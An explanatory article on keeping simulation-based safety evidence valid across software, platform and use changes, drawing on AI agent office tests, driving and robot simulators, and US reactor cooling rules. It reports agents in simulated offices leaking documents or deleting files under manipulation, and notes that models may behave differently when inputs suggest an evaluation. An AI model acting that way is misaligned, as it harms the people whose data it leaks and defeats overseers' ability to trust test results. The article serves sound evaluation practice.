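# Version control and revalidation triggers for simulation-based safety evidence in AI evaluation

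## What a simulated safety result depends on

Simulation-based safety evidence is a record of how a system behaved in an artificial setting, offered as a reason to trust the system in the real one. Engineers rely on it where real trials would cost too much, take too long or hurt people. For example, they simulate how a reactor core cools after a pipe breaks, and they test automated cars in simulated traffic. Developers of AI agents (language models that act through software tools) also use simulations. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, discusses driving simulators alongside "mock worlds" of synthetic websites, documents and emails, in which testers plant hazards such as secrets or malicious instructions.

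A simulated safety result holds for the system the testers ran and the equipment they ran it on. Version control tracks both. A revalidation trigger is a condition, written down in advance, that requires someone to recheck the evidence after a change.

### An agent in a simulated office

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni et al., 2025) is a test of this kind for office work. The agent gets a command line, a file system, a web browser and local copies of real office programs for file sharing, code storage and issue tracking. Language models play its colleagues, some of whom try to manipulate it. After each of the 356 tasks, a script checks the simulated office for harm, such as a deleted file or a leaked document, and another language model, the judge, reviews the agent's reasoning and actions. Across the seven models tested, the judge found unsafe behavior in 49 to 73 percent of the tasks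 in which the agent reached the hazard.

In a smaller, invented case, a company wants an agent to file documents, update the issue tracker and answer messages for its staff. An evaluator writes 300 office tasks and runs each four times. The agent reaches the hazard in 800 of the 1,200 runs, and in 24 of those it does something unsafe, such as copying a salary list to a public folder. The evaluator reports an unsafe rate of 3 percent.

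The agent is the *system under test*. Everything else that went into the 3 percent result is the *platform*: the simulated office, the tasks (or scenarios), the scoring code, the settings, the computers, and the *harness*, which is the software that gives the model its observations and tools and carries out its actions. Vehicle regulators call a platform's combined simulation tools a *toolchain*. But if the company will ship part of the harness inside its product, that part belongs to the system under test.

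The platform can change the figure substantially by affecting how many runs reach the hazard. A third of the invented runs never reached it. In the real study, 35 to 49 percent didn't, mostly because agents got lost on web pages, failed to log in or misused a tool. If an update made the simulated login page easier and all 1,200 runs reached the hazard, an equally careful agent would produce 36 unsafe runs instead of 24.

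### Four kinds of change

A year later the company still has its 3 percent and wants to know whether it can rely on it.

The provider may have released a new model, or the company may have rewritten the agent's standing instructions. The earlier safety result then describes an agent the company no longer uses, and the evaluator has to test the new one. Such changes may go unannounced. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns that a provider's configuration changes can degrade a model in ways that are hard to see in overall scores. Two providers can also serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

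Changing the simulation platform can alter what a test measures even when the agent stays the same. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) took 40 tasks from an existing test of computer-using agents, kept the users' instructions, and changed the simulated environment so that a careless route to the goal would cause harm. An agent without guardrails completed 62.2 percent of the resulting 45 tasks safely and 37.8 percent unsafely. The users had not asked for anything harmful. The hazard came from the state of the simulated computer, so a simulator update could add or remove it.

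After such an update, the 3 percent figure is still valid for the old platform, but evaluators can't compare it with newer figures until they have measured the update's effect. They do this with a *bridging study*, running the same agents on both platforms and comparing the results. Before the study, they should set an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference they will accept as harmless, based on how important the result is.

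Then the company lets the agent approve invoices. The evidence is as good as before for filing and messages, but the 300 tasks contained no invoices. The intended use has changed even though no file has, so comparing versions will not reveal the change. The record of the test therefore has to state the intended use in words.

A simulated result can also become outdated when the real office changes. Staff might switch to a new chat program, or attackers might find a new way to hide instructions in documents. If the simulator isn't updated, a rerun would return 3 percent again, and someone might wrongly take that as evidence that the result still holds. Only a fresh comparison with the real office can show whether the simulator still represents it.

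### How pinning works

*Pinning* fixes a component to one exact version so that it cannot change unnoticed. Most software arrives under a label such as "v1.0.1" or "latest", which its owner can move to different code. *Why you should pin your GitHub Actions by commit hash*, by the consultancy Nearform, demonstrates how an intruder can delete the tag v1.0.1 from a small program and attach it to different code. The next person who requests v1.0.1 then runs the different code without having changed any of their own.

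In March 2025, attackers put malicious code behind the existing tags of tj-actions/changed-files, an add-on that tens of thousands of software projects ran automatically (Lullabot, *Always pin GitHub Actions to a commit hash*, 2026). Projects that referred to the add-on by tag ran the malicious code and exposed their secrets. Projects that named an exact commit, meaning one stored state of the code, were unaffected, according to the blogger tenthirtyam. GitHub, which hosts such projects, now lets administrators block any add-on that a project doesn't identify by its full commit hash (GitHub, 2025).

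The commit is safe because its name is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the content that changes if the content is altered. Anyone who requests content by its hash can recompute the hash on what arrives and reject a mismatch. According to GitHub's documentation, quoted in a ticket in the Apache Beam software project, an attacker would need a SHA-1 collision to defeat this check, meaning a second valid object with the same hash. Researchers have produced collisions for SHA-1, an older function, but none for the newer SHA-256. A hash doesn't preserve the content, so a careful evaluator keeps a copy in case the owner deletes the original.

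For the simulated office, the evaluator first records the full commit hash of the evaluation code and checks that there were no uncommitted changes when the test ran. The evaluator then records the external packages that the code uses. Projects usually specify these loosely ("version 2.30 or later"), so the version installed can depend on the date. A *lock file* records the exact version of every package installed, including those that other packages require, usually with a hash for each.

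The office comes as a container image, a bundle of programs, libraries and system files that runs the same way on many machines. Image tags can also be moved, and Docker's *Image digests* recommends using the digest, a SHA-256 hash of the image's content, instead. One tag can cover several images, one for each type of processor, and each has its own digest, so the evaluator should record the digest of the image that actually ran. The digest doesn't cover anything the office downloads after it starts, so the evaluator has to hash the mock documents and databases separately if they are stored outside the image.

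Drivers and hardware lie outside the container. They matter most when the evaluator runs a language model or a graphics-heavy simulator on their own machines. NVIDIA, which makes most of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run AI models, warns that the same function with the same inputs may not give bit-identical results on GPUs of different architectures. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a paper on variability in language models, also lists driver versions and library updates as causes. In *Is VBIOS version significant to report for reproducibility?*, one forum user found that training results on cards of the same model split into two sets by firmware version. This is a single anecdote, but recording the firmware version takes only one line.

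Pinning does not work for models that a provider hosts. The evaluator reaches the judge, the simulated colleagues and often the agent itself through a model name, which is only a label, and has no file to hash. The evaluator can record the dated version, the provider and the test date, and rerun a small set of check questions now and then to see whether the answers have changed.

### Why the same seed can give a different run

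Programs that need random numbers use a pseudo-random generator, which turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. The same seed gives the same sequence, but it may not give the same run. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the manual for a widely used machine-learning library, states that identical results are not guaranteed across releases, across platforms, or between an ordinary processor and a GPU. One program may also contain several generators, and the evaluator has to seed each of them. Some routines time several algorithms at the start and keep the fastest, so the choice can differ between runs on the same machine.

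Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt when no random numbers are involved. At each step, a model scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). At a setting called temperature zero, the program always picks the token with the highest score, so it makes no random choice. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports that when the lab asked one model for 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero, it got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

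Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The lab found that the variation comes from the number of requests the server handles together. A busy server forms larger batches, and the software splits up its sums differently for a larger batch, which shifts the scores slightly. When two tokens are nearly tied, this shift can change which one is chosen. A customer's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Many people attribute the variation to a GPU's parallel cores finishing in an unpredictable order, but the lab got the same bits every time when it repeated the same multiplication 1,000 times on the same data.

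The lab rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the deterministic version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how an open-source serving program adopted the method, but this helps only evaluators who host the model themselves.

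These differences grow during an office task. Changing one word in a message to a simulated colleague can bring a different reply, which leads the agent to open another folder, and the run ends differently. This is why each task is run four times. Even on a perfectly pinned platform, two tests of the same agent can differ by as much as 1.7 percentage points by chance (at the 95 percent level, treating the 800 runs as independent draws). A second figure of 4 percent would not indicate that anything had changed.

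### A sample configuration record

A *configuration record* is the stored list of exact versions, settings and seeds behind a result. The International Network asks evaluators to keep full logs together with the model version, provider, commit hash and all relevant settings. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

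Software can collect much of this. Inspect, the harness of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), stores the code's commit, whether the code had uncommitted edits, the package versions, the limits, the scorers, and any settings an operator changed during the run. The specification in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* has no named field for the image digest, driver or hardware, so an evaluator has to add those as free-form notes. A full record for the invented office test could look like this.

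| Field | Sample entry | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Filing, issue tracking and messages for the staff of one company; no payments | A manager cites the result for work that no task covered |
| Agent's model | Dated version of 12 June 2026; provider; no run fell back on another model | The provider alters the model behind an unchanged name |
| Agent's instructions and tools | Hash of the standing instructions and of the tool list | An edited agent passes for the one in the test |
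| Safeguards | Provider's filters on, as in the product | Readers take a result with filters for one without |
| Generation settings | Temperature 0.7; medium reasoning effort; at most 8,000 tokens per answer | A new default makes the agent more or less careful |
| Evaluation code | Full commit hash; no uncommitted edits | The stored code differs from the code that ran |
| Harness and packages | Harness version; hash of the lock file | An update changes how the harness cuts off answers or reads tool calls |
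| Simulator image | SHA-256 digest for the processor type in use | Someone rebuilds the office under the same tag |
| Office content | Hash of the files and databases; fresh copy for every run | Leftovers from one run help or hinder the next |
| Network | Closed; local copies of all services | A live website changes, or the agent finds answers online |
| Simulated clock | 2 March 2026, 09:00 | Passwords expire and runs fail before the hazard |
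| Tasks | Version 1.2.0; 300 task names; hash | Somebody drops the hard tasks and the rate falls |
| Simulated colleagues | Model version; hash of their instructions; temperature | A more persuasive colleague puts more pressure on the agent |
| Limits per run | 40 turns; 30 minutes; 200,000 tokens | A tighter limit ends runs before any harm occurs |
| Rule checks | Commit hash of the scripts | A corrected script relabels the same conduct |
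| Judge | Model version; hash of the grading instructions; agreement with 100 human gradings | A new judge grades the same transcript differently |
| Counting rule | Unsafe runs divided by runs that reached the hazard: 24 of 800 | Runs that broke down early count as safe |
| Repeats and seeds | Four runs per task; a seed for each generator | One lucky run stands for the agent's usual conduct |
| Hardware and drivers | Processor; GPU model and number; driver and firmware versions | Rounding differs, or a slow machine hits the time limit |
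| Changes during the run | None | The settings at launch differ from those at the end |
| Logs | Location and hash of all 1,200 transcripts | Nobody can rescore the runs or check the exclusions |
| Validation | Report number, date, and the use that it covers | Nobody notices that no one ever compared the office with a real one |

Even the rows that look minor can affect a result, as the change history of a harness shows. UK AISI's changelog for Inspect lists a recent fix after which long answers from Google's Gemini models no longer stop at an output cap. An agent built on Gemini could score differently before and after that fix, even with the same model, tasks and seed. Turn limits can also change a result. *SafePro* (2026), a safety test of agents on professional tasks, allows 25 turns per task by default, so an agent that would have done harm on turn 30 looks safe under that limit.

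### Repeating, reproducing and validating

People use "reproducible" for achievements of quite different value. An evaluator repeats a run by starting the same pinned platform with the same inputs and getting the same transcript. Reproducing a result means carrying out the whole test again, perhaps in another laboratory, and finding an unsafe rate close to the original 3 percent, even if no two transcripts match. Both are possible even when the simulated office is unlike any real workplace.

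Two further checks deal with the simulator itself. *Verification* is checking whether it correctly implements its specification. For example, if the specification bars trainees from the payroll folder, the simulated file share should refuse them access. *Validation* is checking whether the simulator represents reality well enough for a stated use. The International Network notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists external validity (whether results carry over to real conditions) and reproducibility as separate requirements.

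A fully pinned platform can still fail either check. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their two scoring methods and found that in roughly 6 to 15 percent of tasks, depending on the model, the judge rated a run safe even though the script detected real damage. Many of these cases involved credentials and other security issues. Pinning that judge would repeat the same errors in every later test.

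Making a test more repeatable can make it less realistic. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a test of agents that use third-party add-ons, replaces outside services with stubs, small programs that always return the same response. This removes the network as a source of variation. But real services time out and return confusing errors, and the company may need to know how its agent responds. The International Network also warns that models may behave differently when something in their input suggests an evaluation, and a pinned office preserves any such clues.

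Validation therefore needs evidence from outside the simulator. The company could let the agent work in the real office for a month, with a person approving each action, and count how often that person has to stop it in situations like those in the tasks. If the rate is 9 percent in this pilot but was 3 percent in the simulator, the company can use the record to identify which tasks, simulated colleagues and documents produced the lower figure. Someone then has to compare these with the real office to learn which of them misrepresent it. Repeating all or part of that comparison after a change that might make the simulator and the office match less closely is called *revalidation*.

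## Driving and robot simulators: how results shift between platforms and versions

Many simulators used to test automated cars run on game engines, the software that moves objects and draws images in video games. CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, runs on the Unreal Engine. Several research groups have measured how much results from CARLA and competing simulators change when the car's software stays the same.

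A scenario that passed last week may fail today because the same simulator behaved differently on a second run (run-to-run variation), someone upgraded the simulator (version change), or someone moved the test to another simulator that models the scene differently (simulator disagreement). These causes look the same in a list of results.

Suppose an engineer has 200 driving scenarios, and in 40 of them the car crashes in half of all runs. The engineer runs every scenario once before an upgrade and once after. Even if the upgrade changed nothing, each of the 40 has a 50% chance of giving a different result the second time. About 20 results will change, and anything from 14 to 26 would be unremarkable, so the engineer can't attribute 24 changes to the upgrade. If the simulator repeated itself exactly, even one changed result would show that the upgrade had an effect. The engineer therefore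 has to compare repeated runs of the old version with each other before comparing that version with anything else.

### The same test, run again

In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) measured how much repeated runs of the same scene vary in CARLA. They used no driving software. Cars and pedestrians followed fixed routes at a simulated T-junction, so any variation had to come from the simulator or the computer. They ran each of six scenes 1,000 times and logged the position of every car and pedestrian ten times per simulated second. For each moment, they calculated the standard deviation of each position across the runs and reported the largest value.

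They also chose to accept up to one centimeter of variation, because a tolerance of one meter would not separate a collision from a near miss, and a trillionth of a meter would flag harmless rounding. To imitate a busy machine, they ran other programs alongside CARLA that used up to 95 percent of the processor and graphics card.

| Scene | Largest deviation, any load | Largest deviation, load up to 75% and before any collision |
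|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, one car hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | practically zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without collision | practically zero | practically zero |

The load matters because a game engine divides its work among many threads, and the operating system decides when each one runs. As on a busy language-model server, this timing can change the order in which numbers are added, and therefore the rounding. Giving CARLA priority over the other programs reduced the variation at 75 percent load but didn't remove it. In an earlier trial, the engine's own settings for more deterministic behavior didn't help significantly.

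In the scene where a car hits a pedestrian, the second car was not involved in the collision, but its path also began to vary between runs about five seconds later. The team suggests ending a test at the moment of impact. If an evaluator lets the simulation continue and counts further crashes, the count partly reflects random variation between runs.

In a preliminary trial, 997 of 1,000 repeats agreed almost perfectly and three were off by around ten centimeters. If that rate is typical, the probability of seeing no deviation is roughly 74 percent for an evaluator who repeats a test 100 times and 5 percent for one who repeats it 1,000 times. The 75 percent threshold is specific to one desktop computer running CARLA version 0.9.6, and Chance and colleagues offer their procedure for use elsewhere, rather than that number.

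In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) counted the tests whose verdict changed between runs, because a car that drifts by a few centimeters may still pass. They generated random tests for five combinations of simulator and driving system and ran each test ten times. They called a test "hard flaky" if it passed at least once and failed at least once. The table gives the share of hard flaky tests for each requirement.

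| Simulator and driving system | Stay in lane | Keep clear of vehicles | Keep clear of sidewalk and objects | Arrive in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 6.0% | 6.6% | 16.3% | 4.0% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (100 tests) | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 66.9% | 74.4% | 32.8% | 22.7% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, empty one-lane road | 0.9% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

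Each row except Transfuser's is based on 1,000 tests. Pylot and Transfuser both drove in CARLA and still differed by a factor of more than 30 on lane keeping, so the results depend heavily on the driving system. Amini and colleagues conclude that CARLA is the less flaky simulator, but no driving system ran in both simulators, so their figures can't separate the simulator's effect from the driving system's.

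Some testers have discarded flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1 to 5 percent of tests were flaky and excludes them from its dataset. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests to see whether discarding them is wise. In one, the street vanished and the car no longer stood on the ground. The other 39 showed physically possible events, with an unstable controller in 11 and ordinary driving with small differences in 28. Such tests may be flaky because the car is close to failing, so deleting them could remove some of the most informative cases.

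Running each test once isn't safe either. When Pylot was tested on its distance from other vehicles, 19 tests failed in single runs and 66 failed when the worst of ten runs was counted. Taking the worst result can't lower the count, so the two numbers measure different things, and an evaluator should state which one a report contains. At an average of 5.6 minutes per run, ten runs of the 1,000 Pylot tests take about 39 days of computing. The group trained classifiers that need only a single run to flag tests whose results vary noticeably, with F1-scores (a combined measure of misses and false alarms, where 100 percent is perfect) of 82 to 96 percent. An evaluator could then repeat only the flagged tests.

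Nondeterminism has persisted through several CARLA releases. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 benchmark scenarios ten times each in CARLA 0.9.15 with a newer driving system, TransFuser++. The number of safety violations changed between runs in 96 scenarios (43.6 percent). Their previous paper, *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (2025), found a share above 31 percent. Checking for any change in the number of violations is stricter than comparing pass or fail, since a run with one collision and a run with two count as different. In MetaDrive, a lighter simulator with simpler traffic and no pedestrians, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky.

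Osikowicz and colleagues also compared what the car sensed and did, step by step, to find where two runs diverge. Runs of all 220 CARLA scenarios diverged at some point, though 124 of the scenarios still produced the same violations every time. In 217 scenarios the runs differed within the first three observations, so the most likely source is the way CARLA sets up a scenario, which its developers could perhaps fix. They also report that the similarity of two CARLA runs falls below 10 percent within 12 simulated seconds. This figure makes the runs seem more different than they are, because it is the product of the similarities of some 480 successive observations and actions. An average match of 99.5 percent at each step is enough to produce it.

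The results varied a lot for the requirements on vehicle collisions and keeping up with traffic, but hardly at all for the one on red lights. CARLA 0.9.15 has a known fault in its collision detection, which may explain part of the variation in collisions. If so, that part comes from the scoring, and an evaluator who fixed only the physics would miss it.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) includes a mobile robot among its test systems with random behavior and lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency as possible sources of variation in simulators.

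### A new engine under an old name

These experiments each used one version of a given simulator, so they can't show how an upgrade changes results. Results from CARLA 0.9.6 and 0.9.15 both vary from run to run, but the two teams measured different things, so their figures don't show whether the later version is more repeatable. Chance and colleagues note that the versions of CARLA and Unreal affect results, and they advise testers to keep to one version throughout.

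MuJoCo, a physics engine that calculates how simulated robots move and touch things, provides a clearer case. Researchers use it through libraries of standard tasks, and for many years the main library was OpenAI's Gym. In the Ant task, a four-legged robot learns to run. Its controller used to receive 111 numbers at each step, 84 of which described contact forces on the robot's body parts. The score also included a small penalty for those forces.

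According to a comment in Gym's source code, MuJoCo 2.0 stopped calculating contact forces unless the robot model contained a force sensor. The Ant model had none, so after the upgrade the controller received 84 zeros and the penalty disappeared, but the program didn't crash and the robot still moved. Users reported the zeros on Gym's public issue tracker. The documentation then advised people who wanted to publish results with contact forces to stay on the older engine.

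Gym already had a rule to prevent this sort of confusion. Every task name ends in a version number, which the maintainers raise when they make a change that could affect results. But this change came from the physics engine, and the task was still called Ant-v2. Two researchers could both report an Ant-v2 score even though only one of the simulated robots had received data about its contact with the ground.

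The maintainers repaired the fault in the v4 tasks, whose code makes MuJoCo calculate the forces after every step. They also left the forces out of Ant-v4's default observations, which shrank to 27 numbers. Ant-v5, in Gym's successor Gymnasium, restored all but six of them, for a total of 105 numbers. The six belonged to the fixed world and were always zero. Scores from these versions therefore come from robots that receive different observations by default.

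A single reading of zero was enough to reveal this fault, without 1,000 repeats, because a robot standing on the floor must register some force. A tester who looked only at the final scores would have found the fault much harder to detect, because training the same robot twice with different seeds also gives different scores. After every upgrade, it is therefore worth checking a few intermediate values with known answers as well as comparing results.

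### The same scenario in another simulator

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested one pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators, PreScan 2019.1 and Pro-SiVIC 2018.0. The system, PeVi, warns the driver of a pedestrian ahead but doesn't brake. They simplified the scene to a straight road with one car and one person crossing from the right, and varied only the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed.

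In each simulator, a search program found 400 scenarios that brought the car and pedestrian dangerously close. The team called a scenario unsafe if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. PreScan produced 229 unsafe scenarios (57 percent) and Pro-SiVIC produced 236 (59 percent). From these totals alone, a reader would conclude that the simulators agree.

The team then ran each simulator's scenarios in the other. Of PreScan's 229 unsafe scenarios, only 78 remained unsafe in Pro-SiVIC, while 38 of its 171 safe scenarios became unsafe, so the verdict changed in 189 of 400. Of Pro-SiVIC's 236 unsafe scenarios, 212 remained unsafe in PreScan, and all 164 safe ones remained safe, so only 24 of 400 verdicts changed.

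Of the 151 PreScan cases that turned safe, 106 did so because the simulators moved the car and the pedestrian differently, so the two no longer came close enough to count as a near miss. In the other 45, PeVi detected a pedestrian it had missed in PreScan. The search may also have enlarged the difference between simulators, because it looked for unsafe scenarios within one simulator and so probably favored those that depended on that simulator's peculiarities.

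The disagreement makes it harder for an engineer to repair PeVi. Failures clustered at high car speeds in PreScan, but mostly at certain walking directions and speeds in Pro-SiVIC. The only condition common to both was a car speed of at least 72 km/h, at which every scenario was unsafe.

Run-to-run variation could have made this comparison unreliable. About a fifth of the messages from Pro-SiVIC never reached PeVi, so the team ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most frequent values. They judged that the lost messages then made no difference. Other differences remained. License terms forced the team to use separate computers, and the default pedestrian was a man in PreScan and a woman in Pro-SiVIC, with different clothes and running styles. A customer switching simulators would also encounter such differences, but they make it hard to tell which part of the platform changed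 a given verdict.

When two simulators disagree about a scenario, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) combines two simulators and prioritizes the failures on which they agree. Together they predicted a lane-keeping system's failures on a digital twin (a virtual copy of a physical system) better than either did alone. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) also recommends combining simulators as a remedy for flaky tests. But two simulators can share a mistake, and the digital twin used as the benchmark in the 2023 study was itself a simulation.

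Comparison with a physical car is slower and messier. *Challenges of Virtual Validation and Verification for Automotive Functions* (Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad, 2025) describes a three-year project in which nine partners shared data from one instrumented Volvo XC90 and tested five use cases both on a track and in simulation. At the end, seven participants listed what had gone wrong, and the organizers sent a survey to all partners. The resulting list of 17 challenges is evidence of how hard the comparison is, but it doesn't measure how far the toolchains differed.

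Sensors failed on the track and left gaps in the data. Real and simulated logs used different time steps, and the partners had to align them afterward. Suppliers kept the details of their sensors secret, so the simulation teams had to guess how a real sensor behaves in bad weather. Track time was short, and some measurements had little or no documentation, so nobody could later reconstruct exactly what the simulator was supposed to match.

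Physical tests also vary from run to run, because of weather, terrain and sensor drift. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) treat a simulator's own variation as complicating measurement of the gap between simulation and reality, but not as the gap itself. One participant in the Volvo project complained that too few track runs per scenario made it difficult to draw statistically significant conclusions, and proposed accepting a simulation if its results fall within the spread of the real runs. That would give the engineer a usable equivalence margin, provided there is funding for enough track time to measure the spread.

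## Reactor cooling calculations: a numerical limit that forces re-analysis

US nuclear regulators set one number for every plant instead of measuring a spread for each test. A company that runs a power reactor must show by calculation that the fuel would survive a burst cooling pipe. It may rely on the same computer programs for decades, while engineers improve them and find mistakes in them. If these changes and mistakes shift the main result by more than 50 °F (28 °C), the company has 30 days to report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and propose a new analysis or another remedy.

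### What the calculation produces

A reactor's fuel is ceramic uranium pellets stacked inside thin metal tubes called *cladding*. Water flowing past the tubes carries the heat away. If a large pipe breaks, much of that water escapes. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, and the cladding gets hotter until the emergency core cooling system brings the temperature down.

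An *evaluation model* simulates this accident. Its main program typically divides the reactor into small volumes and calculates, in short time steps, how water and steam move between them and how hot the pellets and cladding become. Engineers run the model for breaks of different sizes in different places to find the worst one. They watch most closely the *peak cladding temperature*, the highest temperature that any part of the cladding reaches.

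Very hot cladding reacts with steam, releasing hydrogen and more heat. The metal also absorbs oxygen and turns brittle, so it can shatter when cold water reaches it, and the fragments can block the water's path. Section 50.46 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.46) therefore limits the calculated peak cladding temperature to 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). The text in force in July 2026, eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, also limits oxidation to 17 percent of the cladding's thickness and hydrogen to 1 percent of the amount released if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must keep a shape that water can cool, and the cooling system must keep removing decay heat for as long as necessary.

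The legal definition of an evaluation model covers the programs, their equations and assumptions, the input values, the handling of input and output, and any steps that engineers carry out outside the programs. A company may build the model on a list of prescribed assumptions or make it realistic. For a realistic model, the company has to compare the model with experiments, estimate the uncertainty, and show a high probability that the reactor would stay within the limits.

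### From a correction to a report

The company must estimate how much each change to the model, and each error in it, shifts the peak temperature calculated for the worst accident. Mistakes in applying the model also count, such as a wrong number in an input file, even if the program itself has no errors.

A change or error is *significant* if it shifts that temperature by more than 50 °F in either direction. Smaller ones become significant together when their sizes, added up without plus or minus signs, exceed 50 °F:

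|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δₙ| > 50 °F

Each Δ is the estimated effect of one change or error. Suppose a plant's calculated peak is 1,900 °F. An engineer corrects the flow rate of a pump, which adds 30 °F, and later installs a better heat-transfer equation, which subtracts 25 °F. The peak is now 1,905 °F, a net shift of 5 °F. But the sizes of the two changes add up to 55 °F, so the company has to send a 30-day report.

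| What the company finds | What it must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| A change or error that affects the calculated temperature | Report what it is and its estimated effect | At least once a year |
| A significant change or error | Send the same report with a proposed schedule for re-analysis or other action | Within 30 days |
| A corrected result outside one of the limits | Report it as a safety event and propose steps to meet the limits | Immediate steps, with notification deadlines in other sections |

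Re-analysis means running the full calculation again with all the corrections in place, which gives the plant a new baseline. The company can propose a different action if it would show the plant meets the limits. Unless the plant already has an approved scheduling system, NRC staff set the timetable within 60 days of receiving the proposal. Companies that hold approvals for standard reactor designs have the same reporting deadlines and must also notify every company whose license or license application relies on the design.

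### Aging fuel at the McGuire plant

In 2012 many plants had to apply this procedure to the same error. Uranium fuel conducts heat less well as it ages because radiation damages the pellets, fission products build up and the pellets crack. An old pellet therefore runs hotter and holds more heat when the pipe breaks, and some of that heat passes into the cladding. Many older fuel programs left this effect out.

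In the NRC transcript *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Thermal Hydraulic Phenomena Subcommittee* (2013), NRC engineer Paul Clifford explained the omission to the agency's independent advisers. Test data on the effect were inconclusive when the agency approved those programs. Convincing measurements began to come from the Halden research reactor in Norway in the early 1990s.

The older programs had passed their checks partly because two errors offset each other. Hotter fuel releases more gas into the space around the pellets, and engineers can measure that gas by puncturing a used fuel rod. A program that underestimated the fuel's temperature would also have underestimated the gas. Its developers therefore raised an adjustable number, the rate at which gas moves through the pellet, until the predicted amount of gas matched the measurements, but the predicted temperature was still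 wrong. The temperature was much harder to check. Ken Geelhood of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory told the same meeting that nobody could measure it outside Halden.

The NRC warned the industry about the effect in 2009. In December 2011 Westinghouse, which supplied many plants with their models, told the agency that the peak at one plant could rise by more than 100 °F. The NRC responded with Information Notice 2011-21, warning that the error could push several plants' results past 2,200 °F. In a news release of February 17, 2012, the NRC announced that it had asked for analyses of 11 reactors, all with reported peaks above 2,000 °F, and had sent copies to 23 others that used Westinghouse's models. If the answers didn't show that a reactor met the regulations, staff would recommend restrictions on how it could operate.

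The two reactors at Duke Energy's McGuire plant in North Carolina were among the 11. Duke sent its 30-day report on March 16, three days before the deadline. A later annual report, *Report Pursuant to 10 CFR 50.46* (Annacone, 2013), lists the changes that led to the plant's new figure.

| Entry for McGuire | Effect on peak temperature |
|---|---|
| Last full analysis | 2,028 °F |
| Errors reported from 2001 to 2007 | +117 °F |
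| Lower conductivity of aging fuel, combined with the lower peak power of that fuel | +15 °F |
| Fuel program PAD, version 3.4 to version 4.0 | −75 °F |
| Reactor power raised to 101.7 percent of its former level | +16 °F |
| New calculated peak | 2,101 °F |

The errors from 2001 to 2007 had already raised the peak to 2,145 °F, 55 °F below the limit. An increase of 100 °F, as in Westinghouse's example, would have pushed the peak above the limit.

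The last three effects have a net sum of −44 °F and an absolute sum of 106 °F. A rule that considered only the net sum would not have required a 30-day report. However, the new version of PAD alone changed McGuire's result by 75 °F, which was enough to exceed the limit without adding the other effects.

The reason for listing PAD separately is useful to anyone who has to upgrade and correct a simulator at the same time. The engineers first estimated the effect of replacing version 3.4 with version 4.0, then added the loss of conductivity. This amounts to a small bridging study. If they had made both changes at once, the table would have shown a drop of 60 °F, and a reader could have concluded that aging fuel makes the accident milder.

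At the 2013 meeting, Chris Jackson of the NRC said the agency had received 50 to 60 reports from the industry. Some plants estimated little or no effect, while others estimated 200 or 300 degrees. A uniform correction of 100 °F would have been far too large for some plants and far too small for others.

### Why opposite errors don't cancel

The rule gives no reason for adding absolute values, but the McGuire figures suggest one. During the simulated accident, the cladding temperature peaks more than once while water refills the core. Annacone gives estimates for two of these peaks. The loss of conductivity added 114 °F to the first and 15 °F to the second, while the new version of PAD took 75 °F off each. Together, these changes raised the first peak by 39 °F and lowered the second by 60 °F. The annual report tracks the second peak, so someone who read only its net figure wouldn't learn that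 the first had risen.

The same thing can happen between a large break and a small one, or between new fuel and old. Two errors that cancel in the accident currently calculated to be the worst may add up in another, which could then become the worst.

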